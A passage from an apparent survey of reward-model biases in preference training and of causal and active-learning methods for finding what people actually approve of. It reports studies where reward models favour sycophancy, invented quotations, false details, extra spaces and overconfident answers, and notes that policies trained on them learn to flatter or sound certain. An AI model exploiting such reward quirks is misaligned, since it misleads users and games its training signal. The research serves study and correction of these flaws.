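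For sycophancy, skew alone would have been misleading, because the reward models and people favoured the agreeable version at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Part of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human labels. Based on the published agreement rates, all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. When the judges split two to one, three other people could easily have chosen differently, so even a perfect model of average opinion would show some miscalibration.

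### From the training data to the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. An answer won 65.5% of the time when only it used a list, and 54.4% of the time when only it contained jargon. Jargon was therefore correlated with approval in the data, although people mostly rejected it when it was added to an answer. A likely explanation is that writers who know more use more technical terms, and judges liked the knowledge.

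On the controlled pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices, so the models favored features that people slightly disfavored on average. But the average for people combines structure, which they liked, with features they disliked, so it is a poor guide to their preference on any one feature.

The imbalance in the data does not explain everything. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the controlled pairs. People disliked added length in the controlled pairs, so the reward models can hardly have learned to favour longer answers from a simple preference for them in this sample. The cause could be the rest of the dataset, combinations of features, or the language model each reward model was built from.

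To correct the reward models, the researchers took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. They rewrote the losing answer to add the feature and still labeled it the loser. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such comparisons per feature, adding some ordinary comparisons for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

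Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration fell by 22.7 points for vagueness (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0) and by 17.0 points for jargon (2.9 to 31.1). It fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, but these three changes could be due to chance. The skew for length fell by 15.2 points, so the reward models chose the longer version less often, but they didn't get much better at predicting when people would prefer it.

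The results for structure show a risk of this method. The feature always appears in the losing answer in the new comparisons, so the reward model learns to penalise it. That helps when people dislike the feature, but people liked lists. A developer who assumes every surface feature is spurious without checking human judgements could make a reward model worse at predicting approval.

### Reward models judged by correct answers

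*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers instead of using human votes. Three were from the newer Skywork-V2 family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model based on the language model DeBERTa. The researchers could therefore tell when a reward model preferred a wrong answer, but they did not measure whether people would have made the same mistake.

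The test for length used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or verbose.

| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the verbose correct answer | Picks the verbose one after correction |
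|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model mostly picked verbose answers, and it could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. The four newer models were biased toward short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

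The same four models also show why correlation is a poor guide to what changes a score. On RewardBench 2, a newer and broader test, their scores had a positive correlation with length, between 0.27 and 0.47. But adding words to a correct mathematics answer made the models more likely to choose a wrong one. The two tests use different prompts, so the effect of length may differ between them. The longer answers on RewardBench 2 may also be better for other reasons.

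Two other known biases persisted, the first of which was overconfidence. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer, the reward models chose it over a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the unhedged one higher. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

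The researchers also tested for sycophancy by taking questions that a reward model answered correctly and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This is a stricter test than asking people which version they like, because agreeing with the user is plainly an error here.

The study also reported two new biases, one of which concerns the position of the correct answer in a list of options. In the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and 7.6 to 17.2 for the newer models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the others favoured the first over the last. Since the researchers moved the answer and kept the question the same, this is good evidence that position itself affects the score.

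The evidence for the other new bias, towards the style of particular language models, is weaker. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.37. The researchers interpret these correlations as sensitivity to style, but they did not rewrite answers from one style into another. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because such text tends to be better.

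### Which biases resist a linear correction?

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and computes the score from it. They averaged the hidden states of answers with a feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

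h′ = h − α (p · h) p

where p · h is the dot product of the two lists, and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, a full correction makes the average score gap between the two groups of example answers exactly zero. It also removes anything else that the reward model encodes in the same direction.

This worked fairly well for length and uncertainty, and for position in some models. As the table shows, it closed most of the gap in length for three of the newer models, but for Skywork-Llama-8B the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Combining the corrections for length, uncertainty and position lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

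The length correction had less practical benefit than the results on the controlled pairs might suggest. In one test, each reward model chose the answer it scored highest out of 64 for each new mathematics problem. The correction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%, but it changed the accuracy of the four newer models by at most 0.2 percentage points. This may be because ordinary answers to the same problem rarely differ in length as much as the controlled pairs did.

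The correction failed for sycophancy. On questions from the BigBench benchmark, Skywork-Qwen-8B originally followed wrong suggestions on 36.5% of the questions it could answer, and correct suggestions on 57.0% of those it could not. After the correction, these rates fell to 16.0% and 16.8%, so the reward model rarely followed users, whether or not they were right. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions more often than before. Whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right, and removing a single direction for agreement cannot take this into account. The signal for model style was also spread over several directions.

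### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Auditors who use controlled pairs must first think of a feature to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated this step with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them:

1. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share.
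2. Another language model rewrites answers to add each proposed feature.
3. The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature, and a judge chooses between them.
4. The program keeps the features that most raise the score and least please the judge. A language model proposes variations on them, and the search repeats.

The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because human judgements are expensive. For a feature A, let R(A) be the average increase in score from adding A, and let J(A) be the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half. The researchers call A a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

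The search covered 20 topics, using computer-generated prompts and one reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B from the previous study. The final test used three rewriting models from different companies to guard against the quirks of a single rewriter. The search produced 17 candidates from seven topics, and ten of the candidates passed the test for both the reward model and the judge.

One of the ten was putting three spaces between words. The search started with typing errors, then moved to repeated words and then extra spaces. In answers about politics, triple spacing raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred it in only 2% of pairs. The effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It averaged only about +0.07 across all 20 topics, so an audit that pooled them could easily have missed it.

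Invented quotations also raised scores. When users asked about events that never happened, adding a made-up statement from an official raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points. In a more general test, false details raised the score by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the false version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a predicted 93% chance of being preferred.

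Some items on the list are less clearly faults. For example, the reward model also favoured answers that suggested believers in conspiracy theories consider seeing a mental health professional if the topic distressed them. The judge usually preferred answers without this addition, but people might not. Wang and colleagues checked the candidate features by hand and removed those they thought people would not mind, but they did not collect human votes. Their results show that certain features change the reward model's score and that another model prefers answers without them, but the effect on human approval has to be inferred.

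Some evidence casts doubt on that inference. Besides the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges, including an earlier Claude model. These judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. A search with such a judge would tend to miss sycophancy, because a feature counts as a bias only if the judge prefers answers without it. Similarly, ending answers about programming with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points but did not count as a bias, because the judge had no preference either way.

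The search also can't find a feature unless it appears in some of the sampled answers, although later variations can lead to rarer ones. And some of these biases may never affect a policy. Few language models would put three spaces between words unprompted, so reinforcement learning might never reward doing so.

### How reward models acquire shortcuts

These audits describe finished reward models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how training produces the shortcuts. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was in the training set 20 times and held out five times. They then calculated

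memorisation = P(correct choice when trained on the comparison) − P(correct choice when it was held out)

A high memorisation value means that the reward model gets a comparison right only after training on it. The researchers measured memorisation in two datasets of conversations in which users rated the answers to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons between answers from 21 language models, and Community Alignment has 137,000 between answers from a single model. The researchers labelled the answers for 84 features and tested which ones predicted memorisation.

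The reward models could usually pick the winner without having seen the comparison when the longer or more complex answer had won, but they tended to have to memorise comparisons that the shorter answer had won. The most strongly memorised comparisons in PRISM included some won by one-word answers. Similarly, the reward models readily predicted wins for answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which a refusal won.

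A large network can memorize the comparisons that break a pattern and still apply the pattern to new answers, which makes the problem of correlated features harder. Its training loss then falls as it would if the network had stopped relying on length, but it still gives higher scores to new answers that are longer.

The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were made. In PRISM, they learned which language models people tended to prefer, recognised them by their style, and memorised the cases where a usually weaker model won. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, which the researchers suspect explains the difference more than education does.

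Memorisation was strongest for comparisons in which the user had a clear preference, where one would expect general rules to be enough. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that this happens because widening the score gap on easy comparisons is a safe way to lower the loss. In PRISM, the training objective also included the size of the user's preference, which may have contributed.

These results are associations, since the researchers did not alter the features to see whether memorisation changed. They also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out data was best after one. Developers who stop earlier should therefore see less memorisation. The main reward model had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

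Some biases seem to be present before any preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten open reward models and found consistent differences that depended on the language model each was built from. Those based on Llama favoured words associated with agency, while those based on Gemma favoured words associated with communion, or connection to others. Balancing the features in a preference dataset may therefore not make a reward model neutral about them.

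## What can be learned only by intervening?

Auditors test whether length affects approval by lengthening answers and asking people to choose between the original and longer versions. Ordinary preference datasets contain few such pairs. These datasets record how often long answers win, which can differ greatly from how often answers would win if someone made them long.

### Observing length and setting length

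Suppose that careful and hasty writers produce equal numbers of answers. Careful writers are correct 90% of the time and write long answers 80% of the time. For hasty writers, the figures are 30% and 20%. Within each group, length and correctness are unrelated. People compare each writer's answer with the same rival answer, choosing the writer's answer if it is correct and the rival if it is not.

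Careful writers produce 80% of the long answers but only 20% of the short ones, so long answers win more often:

P(approval | long) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(approval | short) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Now suppose that an editor tosses a coin to decide each answer's length and changes nothing else. Careful and hasty writers then contribute equally to both lengths:

P(approval | do(long)) = P(approval | do(short)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

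Length has no effect on approval here. The 36-point gap in the recorded data comes entirely from the writers.

A researcher could also find this out without editing answers if the dataset recorded which writers were careful. The data would show that careful writers' answers win 90% of the time and hasty writers' answers win 30%, whatever the length. Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives 60% again. This works only if the researcher has recorded every confounder and each group has produced answers of both lengths.

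Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hierarchy, named after Pearl, of observational, interventional and counterfactual questions, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question open, such as whether an answer that won would still have won at a different length. Suppose that an answer beats its rival half of the time, whether an editor makes it long or short. If half of the judges choose it at either length and the rest never do, a long answer that won would also have won when short. If instead half choose it only when it is long and the other half only when it is short, a long answer that won would have lost when short. The experiment shows a 50% win rate at each length in both cases. Policy training depends mainly on the average effect of changing a feature, so the interventional level is usually enough, although the average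 hides the disagreement between judges.

### Breaking the tie between three reward models

In the earlier two-feature example, more comparisons of the same kind could not separate the reward models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on correctness and length. An interventional query can separate them by asking people which of two answers is better when the answers have the same content but different lengths. Correctness adds the same amount to both scores, so the longer answer scores higher by b, the weight on length. Its predicted chance of winning is σ(b), which is 50%, 73% or 88% under the three models, respectively.

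The number of judgements needed to tell 50% from 73% follows from a standard formula for testing a proportion:

n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the win rate if length does not matter and p₁ is the rate under the split weights. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% risk of finding an effect of length when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.731,

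n = [ (0.980 + 0.373) / 0.231 ]² ≈ 34.3

so about 35 judgements are enough. The researcher would conclude that length matters if the longer answer won at least 24 times or at most 11 times. Telling 50% from 88% takes only about 11 judgements, and telling 73% from 88% takes about 59.

Small effects take many more judgements to detect. If the weight on length were 0.1, the longer answer would win 52.5% of the time, and detecting this would take about 3,100 judgements. The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if 35 people each judged one pair. If one person judged all 35 pairs, the results would mostly reflect that person's taste.

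### When are recorded comparisons enough?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which recorded comparisons can answer interventional questions. They treat a prompt and its two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Each person has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every prompt x and every pair of answers y and y′, which is the choice they would make if they saw them. A dataset contains only one or a few of these outcomes per person. Three conditions are sufficient for recorded win rates to have a causal interpretation:

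- Consistency: the recorded choice is the person's potential outcome for the texts they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: the texts a person sees are unrelated to the choices that person would make.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions, the average potential outcome for a pair of answers equals the win rate among people who saw that pair. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the win rate p into a difference in reward:

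r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer beats another 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1. The two rewards could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, and no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt would show which. These comparisons therefore show which answer is better and by how much, but not whether either is good.

Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts, because nobody will ever see most of the answers a language model could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a smaller set of latent features determines the reward. Some, such as topic, depend only on the prompt, and others, such as correctness or length, also depend on the answer. If these features capture everything that affects the reward, positivity is needed only for combinations of features, which they call latent positivity. A reward model can then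 predict the choice between two new answers from earlier choices between answers with the same features.

The dataset in the two-feature example violates latent positivity because it contains no short correct answers and no long wrong ones. In real datasets, such combinations are more likely to be rare than absent. For example, complete answers are seldom succinct, and questions about work seldom get informal replies.

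A formula from the same paper shows how quickly the useful comparisons disappear. Suppose that people value two features and that the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of comparisons in which one answer is better on one feature and worse on the other is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The two features conflict in 50% of comparisons when they are uncorrelated, 30% when their correlation is 0.6, and 14% when it is 0.9. Only the comparisons with a conflict show directly which feature matters more.

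In the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, each training set contained 15,000 comparisons, and even moderate correlations lowered accuracy on the shifted test set, to 62.0% at a correlation of 0.3 and 59.7% at 0.6. Truthfulness and instruction-following conflicted in every comparison in that test set. This probably explains why even the reward model trained on uncorrelated features did worse there than on ordinary comparisons, half of which it could get right with almost any positive weights.

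### When people write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness often fails because the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt, as with the medical experts described earlier. Suppose that experts choose the answer with more jargon 80% of the time and lay readers 20% of the time, and that experts make 90% of the comparisons involving jargon. The answer with more jargon then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. If equal numbers of experts and lay readers judged randomly assigned prompts, it would win 50%.

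Randomly assigning prompts removes the confounding, but an average of 50% doesn't describe either experts or lay readers. Developers who know which judges are experts can estimate a separate effect for each group. This requires positivity within each group, so some lay readers must judge answers with jargon.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when that overlap disappears. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset with one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each set under the other objective. With both kinds of labels, it was possible to vary how often a judge's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons.

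All the reward models received the judge's objective as an input. The base model fed it into a single network along with the text. A two-headed model used one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each objective. An adversarial version also trained a second network to guess the objective from the representation, and trained the representation to prevent this. This was meant to remove traces of the prompt type that were merely correlated with the objective. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons in which objective and prompt type did not match.

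| Matching comparisons in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on matching comparisons rose instead, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the base model, as the share of matching comparisons in training went from 50% to 100%. A developer who tested only on data like the original would therefore have seen an improvement.

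The two-headed model was already 2.9 points better than the base model when objective and prompt type were unrelated, so not all of its advantage comes from handling confounding. The evidence that adversarial training helps with confounding is clearer, since it added only 0.8 points to the two-headed model at 50% but 2.7 points at 80%. None of the designs worked when there were no mismatched comparisons. Making one training comparison in ten a mismatch raised the adversarial model's accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%, a bigger gain than any change of architecture produced.

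The experiment was also easier than most real cases, because the reward models were given each judge's objective. Developers seldom know why a person chose an answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for brief reasons for their choices, and generating pairs of answers that differ in one latent feature. They add that their conditions for identification are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several environments may allow identification under weaker conditions, which is what invariant risk minimisation aims for.

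### Varying many features at once

Testing one feature per experiment is slow, and people may react differently when only one feature changes. Market researchers have used an alternative called conjoint analysis since the 1970s. They describe each option by a list of attributes, vary several at once, and ask people to choose between the options or rate them.

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) showed which causal effects researchers can identify if they choose the value of every attribute at random. The conjoint literature had recommended a small, systematically selected set of profiles instead. In one of the paper's studies, 311 people chose between hypothetical candidates for US president with eight attributes, including age, religion, income and military service. There were 186,624 possible candidates, and the participants judged only 1,733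 pairs. That was too few to estimate the appeal of every possible candidate, but enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute.

They call this effect the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For income, it answers the following question: if a candidate became rich instead of poor and nothing else about either candidate changed, how much would the chance of being chosen rise, averaged over all the other attributes of both candidates? When the researcher randomises every attribute independently, the estimate is a simple subtraction:

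AMCE = (share of rich candidates chosen) − (share of poor candidates chosen)

The other attributes balance out on average, so the researcher needs no model of how people make decisions.

The same design would work for the two-feature example. Researchers would use separate coin tosses to decide whether each answer is correct or wrong and whether it is long or short, then ask people to compare two such answers. This would produce the short correct answers and long wrong answers that the original data lacked, and one experiment would measure the effects of both correctness and length.

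| Weights (correctness, length) | AMCE of correctness | AMCE of length |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 38 points | 0 points |
| (1, 1) | 21 points | 21 points |
| (0, 2) | 0 points | 38 points |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define a version for reward modelling in which the two answers differ only in the feature of interest. They measure how often the answer with the feature wins, so a feature with no effect scores 50% instead of zero. Under the weights (1, 1), length scores 73%.

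An average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on which other attributes appear and how often. Suppose the weights are 4 for correctness and 1 for length. Lengthening an answer raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% against an otherwise identical rival. If the answer is correct and its short rival is wrong, the chance rises only from 98% to 99%, because there is little room for improvement. The estimated effect of length would therefore be larger in an experiment with many evenly matched pairs than in one with many mismatched pairs, even though people's preferences were the same in both. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving every combination of attributes equal weight by default and always stating the weighting used. They also mention using the real-world distribution, which for a reward model could be the answers that the policy currently gives.

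The method assumes that earlier comparisons do not affect later ones and that the order of the two options does not matter. Researchers can partly check these assumptions by comparing people's first choices with their later ones, and the effects for options shown on the left with those for options on the right. One person's choices also tend to resemble each other, and the results will look more certain than they are unless researchers account for this.

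The calculation of 35 judgements also assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance. A researcher who checked the results after every few judgements and stopped as soon as they looked significant would produce false findings more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) develops methods that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops.

### How many experiments identify a causal graph?

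In conjoint analysis, we already know that attributes affect choices and not the reverse. It is harder to find all the causal relations among variables when any of them might affect any other. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved how many experiments this takes. For N variables, N − 1 experiments are enough if each can randomise only one variable. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. In the worst case, no strategy can do better.

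The saving comes from how experiments test pairs of variables. If a researcher randomises X, observes Y and finds them related, then X affects Y. If they are unrelated, Y may still affect X, because randomising X cuts off all its usual causes. The pair therefore needs a second test, in which the researcher randomises only Y or leaves both alone. With eight variables, four experiments cover every pair:

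1. Randomise variables 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. Randomise variables 1, 2, 5 and 6.
3. Randomise variables 1, 3, 5 and 7.
4. Randomise nothing and observe.

For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one but not the other, and the last experiment provides the second test. Randomising one variable at a time would take seven experiments.

These counts treat each experiment as a complete study with unlimited data, so they don't show how many judgements each one needs. The proof also assumes that the variables have no unmeasured common causes, that there are no feedback loops or selection effects, and that no two causal paths cancel each other out exactly. In *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) found that dropping these assumptions requires only a few more experiments if all the effects are linear. For every pair of variables,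 one experiment must then randomise the first and only observe the second, and another must do the reverse. For 100 variables, this takes nine experiments instead of seven.

Researchers can sometimes only nudge a variable, not fully control it. Asking a writer for exactly 200 words fixes the length, while asking for 50 words more than usual shifts it but leaves it dependent on how much trouble the writer takes. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call the first a structural intervention and the second a parametric one. If researchers can nudge all the variables independently at once, a single experiment is enough, however many variables there are. But this needs larger samples, and unlike full randomisation, a nudge does not remove the influence of hidden common causes.

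Finding the causes of approval is simpler than these general results suggest. As Hyttinen and colleagues note, an experiment that randomises every variable except one reveals all the direct causes of the remaining variable. A conjoint study randomises the listed features and measures approval, so one large experiment can in principle show which of those features cause it. Additional experiments would show how the features affect each other, such as whether adding detail makes an answer seem less clear. These effects matter when an experimenter cannot set all the features independently.

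### Where experiments fall short

Some features of an answer are hard to change separately. Making an answer longer also adds new information, repetition or filler, and people who prefer the longer version may be responding to any of these. In an analysis of language models' answers, *APM* (2026) found that verbosity, sophisticated vocabulary and dense blocks of text rose and fell together, while simple language moved in the opposite direction. A writer might still be able to separate these features, but a language model told to be more verbose may well use fancier words too. Eberhardt and Scheines mention "fat-hand" interventions, which affect two variables at once, and warn that their counts of how many experiments are needed do not apply to such interventions.

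Even a precise edit can change more than the property being tested. To test whether reward models respond to correctness, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* replaced the final answer of a mathematics solution and kept the working. Its reward model lowered the score when the new answer was wrong and raised it when the new answer was right. But the working no longer led to the stated answer, so the edit changed the solution's coherence as well as its correctness.

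In a conjoint study, the experimenter can exclude combinations that make no sense. Hainmueller and colleagues, for example, excluded doctors without a college education from a study of immigration. The study then cannot measure the effect of education among doctors over the excluded range, unless the researcher assumes that the effect is the same in every profession.

People may want a summary to be brief and a story to be long. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a feature of the prompt drops out of a comparison only if it adds the same amount to both answers' rewards. The type of task doesn't do this, because it changes which length is best. An experiment that pools summaries with stories could find no average effect of length even if people cared about length in both, because the opposite preferences could cancel out. For the same reason, the triple spaces described earlier had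 almost no average effect on a reward model's scores, although they had large effects within particular topics.

Experimenters can also randomise the prompts and measure how a feature's effect changes from one prompt to another. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many judgements as detecting an average effect of the same size, because each of the two effects being compared is estimated from half of the data. The relative sizes of conventional interaction effects also depend on which values the researcher chooses as the baseline. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes a measure that avoids this problem.

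Averages combine people who disagree. Suppose a list makes 60% of people more likely to choose an answer by 10 percentage points, and makes the other 40% less likely to choose it by 30 points. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of the list is then −6 points, although most people like it. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend the AMCE as a meaningful summary of individual preferences. It may be the right quantity for a developer building one reward model for everyone, but in this example a policy trained on it would serve the majority badly.

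*Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* presents a way to estimate the effects separately for each person, with some changes to the task design. The main obstacle is the number of questions each person must answer. Detecting even the fairly large effect of length in the two-feature example would take about 35 judgements per person, and small effects would take far more.

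Randomising the length of answers prevents hidden features of the original answers from biasing the estimated effect of length, but it does not reveal what those features are or whether they affect approval. If people respond to warmth and no experiment varies it, a reward model may still attribute the effect of warmth to something that accompanies it in the training data. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* gives examples of different causal structures that no experiment on the observed variables can tell apart, although an experiment that also set the unobserved variables would distinguish them.

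A measured feature may not capture the quality it is meant to represent. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared measurable features of answers with people's perceptions of the corresponding qualities. Most of the features matched those perceptions only weakly, while length and formatting varied with them. Raising an answer's computed clarity score may therefore not make it seem clearer to anyone. The reasons people gave for particular choices matched their perceptions better than the measured features did, which supports the proposal to collect reasons along with choices.

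Software can also suggest features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, proposes features that might explain them, and tests each by adding it to one answer and removing it from another. Its tests measure changes in a reward model's score, so finding out whether the same features cause human approval would take an experiment with people.

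## Which comparisons should people be asked to make?

A randomised design spreads questions evenly over all combinations of features, even after early answers have made some combinations uninformative. Active learning uses fewer questions by choosing each comparison based on the answers so far.

### Expected information

The learner starts with a belief, which gives a probability to every reward function that might describe the person. Take the three pairs of weights on correctness and length from the earlier example, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and suppose that each has a probability of one third. After an answer, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

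new probability of a reward function ∝ old probability × the chance it gave to that answer

Suppose a person prefers a short correct answer to a long wrong one. The three reward functions gave this choice an 88%, 50% and 12% chance, so their probabilities become 59%, 33% and 8%. A comparison between a long correct answer and a short wrong one would have left their probabilities unchanged, because all three give the long correct answer the same 88% chance of being preferred.

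To find useful comparisons in advance, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, calculate the information gain to expect from each:

information gain = H(answer) − average over reward functions of H(answer, if that function is true)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50% and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict from the current belief. The second is high when the two options are so nearly tied that the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the person's true reward function. The best comparisons are therefore those where the rival reward functions strongly favor different answers. The difference between the two terms also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the belief.

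The table gives the chance that the first answer wins under each pair of weights.

| Comparison | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct against short, wrong | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| Two identical answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Long against short, equally correct | 50% | 73% | 88% | 0.09 bits |
| Short, correct against long, wrong | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.32 bits |

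Telling weights of (2, 0) from (1, 1) takes about 11 judgements if people choose between a shorter correct answer and a longer incorrect one, compared with the 35 calculated earlier for answers that differ only in length. But this comparison changes two features at once, so a 50% win rate could mean that both matter equally or that neither matters. In this example, the old comparisons rule out the second possibility because they have already fixed the sum of the weights at 2.

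An earlier selection rule, volume removal, scores a comparison only by how unpredictable the answer is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical options maximise its objective, although nobody can learn anything from the answer. In the table, the identical answers would score as high under volume removal as the comparison in the last row. Volume removal has worked in practice because the optimisation usually stops at another pair before finding an identical one, but the two options in that pair are often nearly tied. People who tried both methods, in simulation and with a real robot, said information gain produced easier questions.

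Choosing one question at a time could miss a better plan for the whole session, but with a finite set of possible questions, it collects at least 63% of the information that the best sequence of the same length would. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as the time it takes to answer, and show that the learner should stop when the result is negative for every available question.

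### Picking an option or making one

A comparison becomes an intervention when someone produces an option with the feature set to a chosen value and holds the other features fixed or randomises them. Selecting a comparison from recorded data doesn't do this, so confounders can still mislead the learner. For example, if it picks a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the correct answer may also sound more confident. The learner is also limited to comparisons between recorded answers, so if none of them are both long and wrong, no selection rule can find the comparison in the last row of the table.

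Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend setting features deliberately and choosing the settings that most reduce uncertainty about which features cause human approval.

Selection alone can still work well when the pool contains some exceptions to the misleading pattern. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) trained image classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training photos, the background matched the bird. Each round of training added labels for the photos the model classified with least confidence, which included far more mismatched photos than a random selection would. On test photos where background and bird were unrelated, this method was 11 percentage points more accurate than random selection, and it matched random selection's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels.

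Active learning helped only networks that had already been trained on other images. Untrained networks gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained networks represented bird and background in ways that were easy to separate, which probably helped them recognise the exceptions. The labels were for single images, though, and "waterbird" is less ambiguous than a preference between two answers.

Results for language models are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters, and other models as judges. Active selection produced win rates no better than random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in a small model, Gemma-2B. In one setting,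 that model's accuracy on general tests changed by an average of −9.6 percentage points with random selection (standard deviation between runs 15.9) and +0.1 with active selection (standard deviation 0.4).

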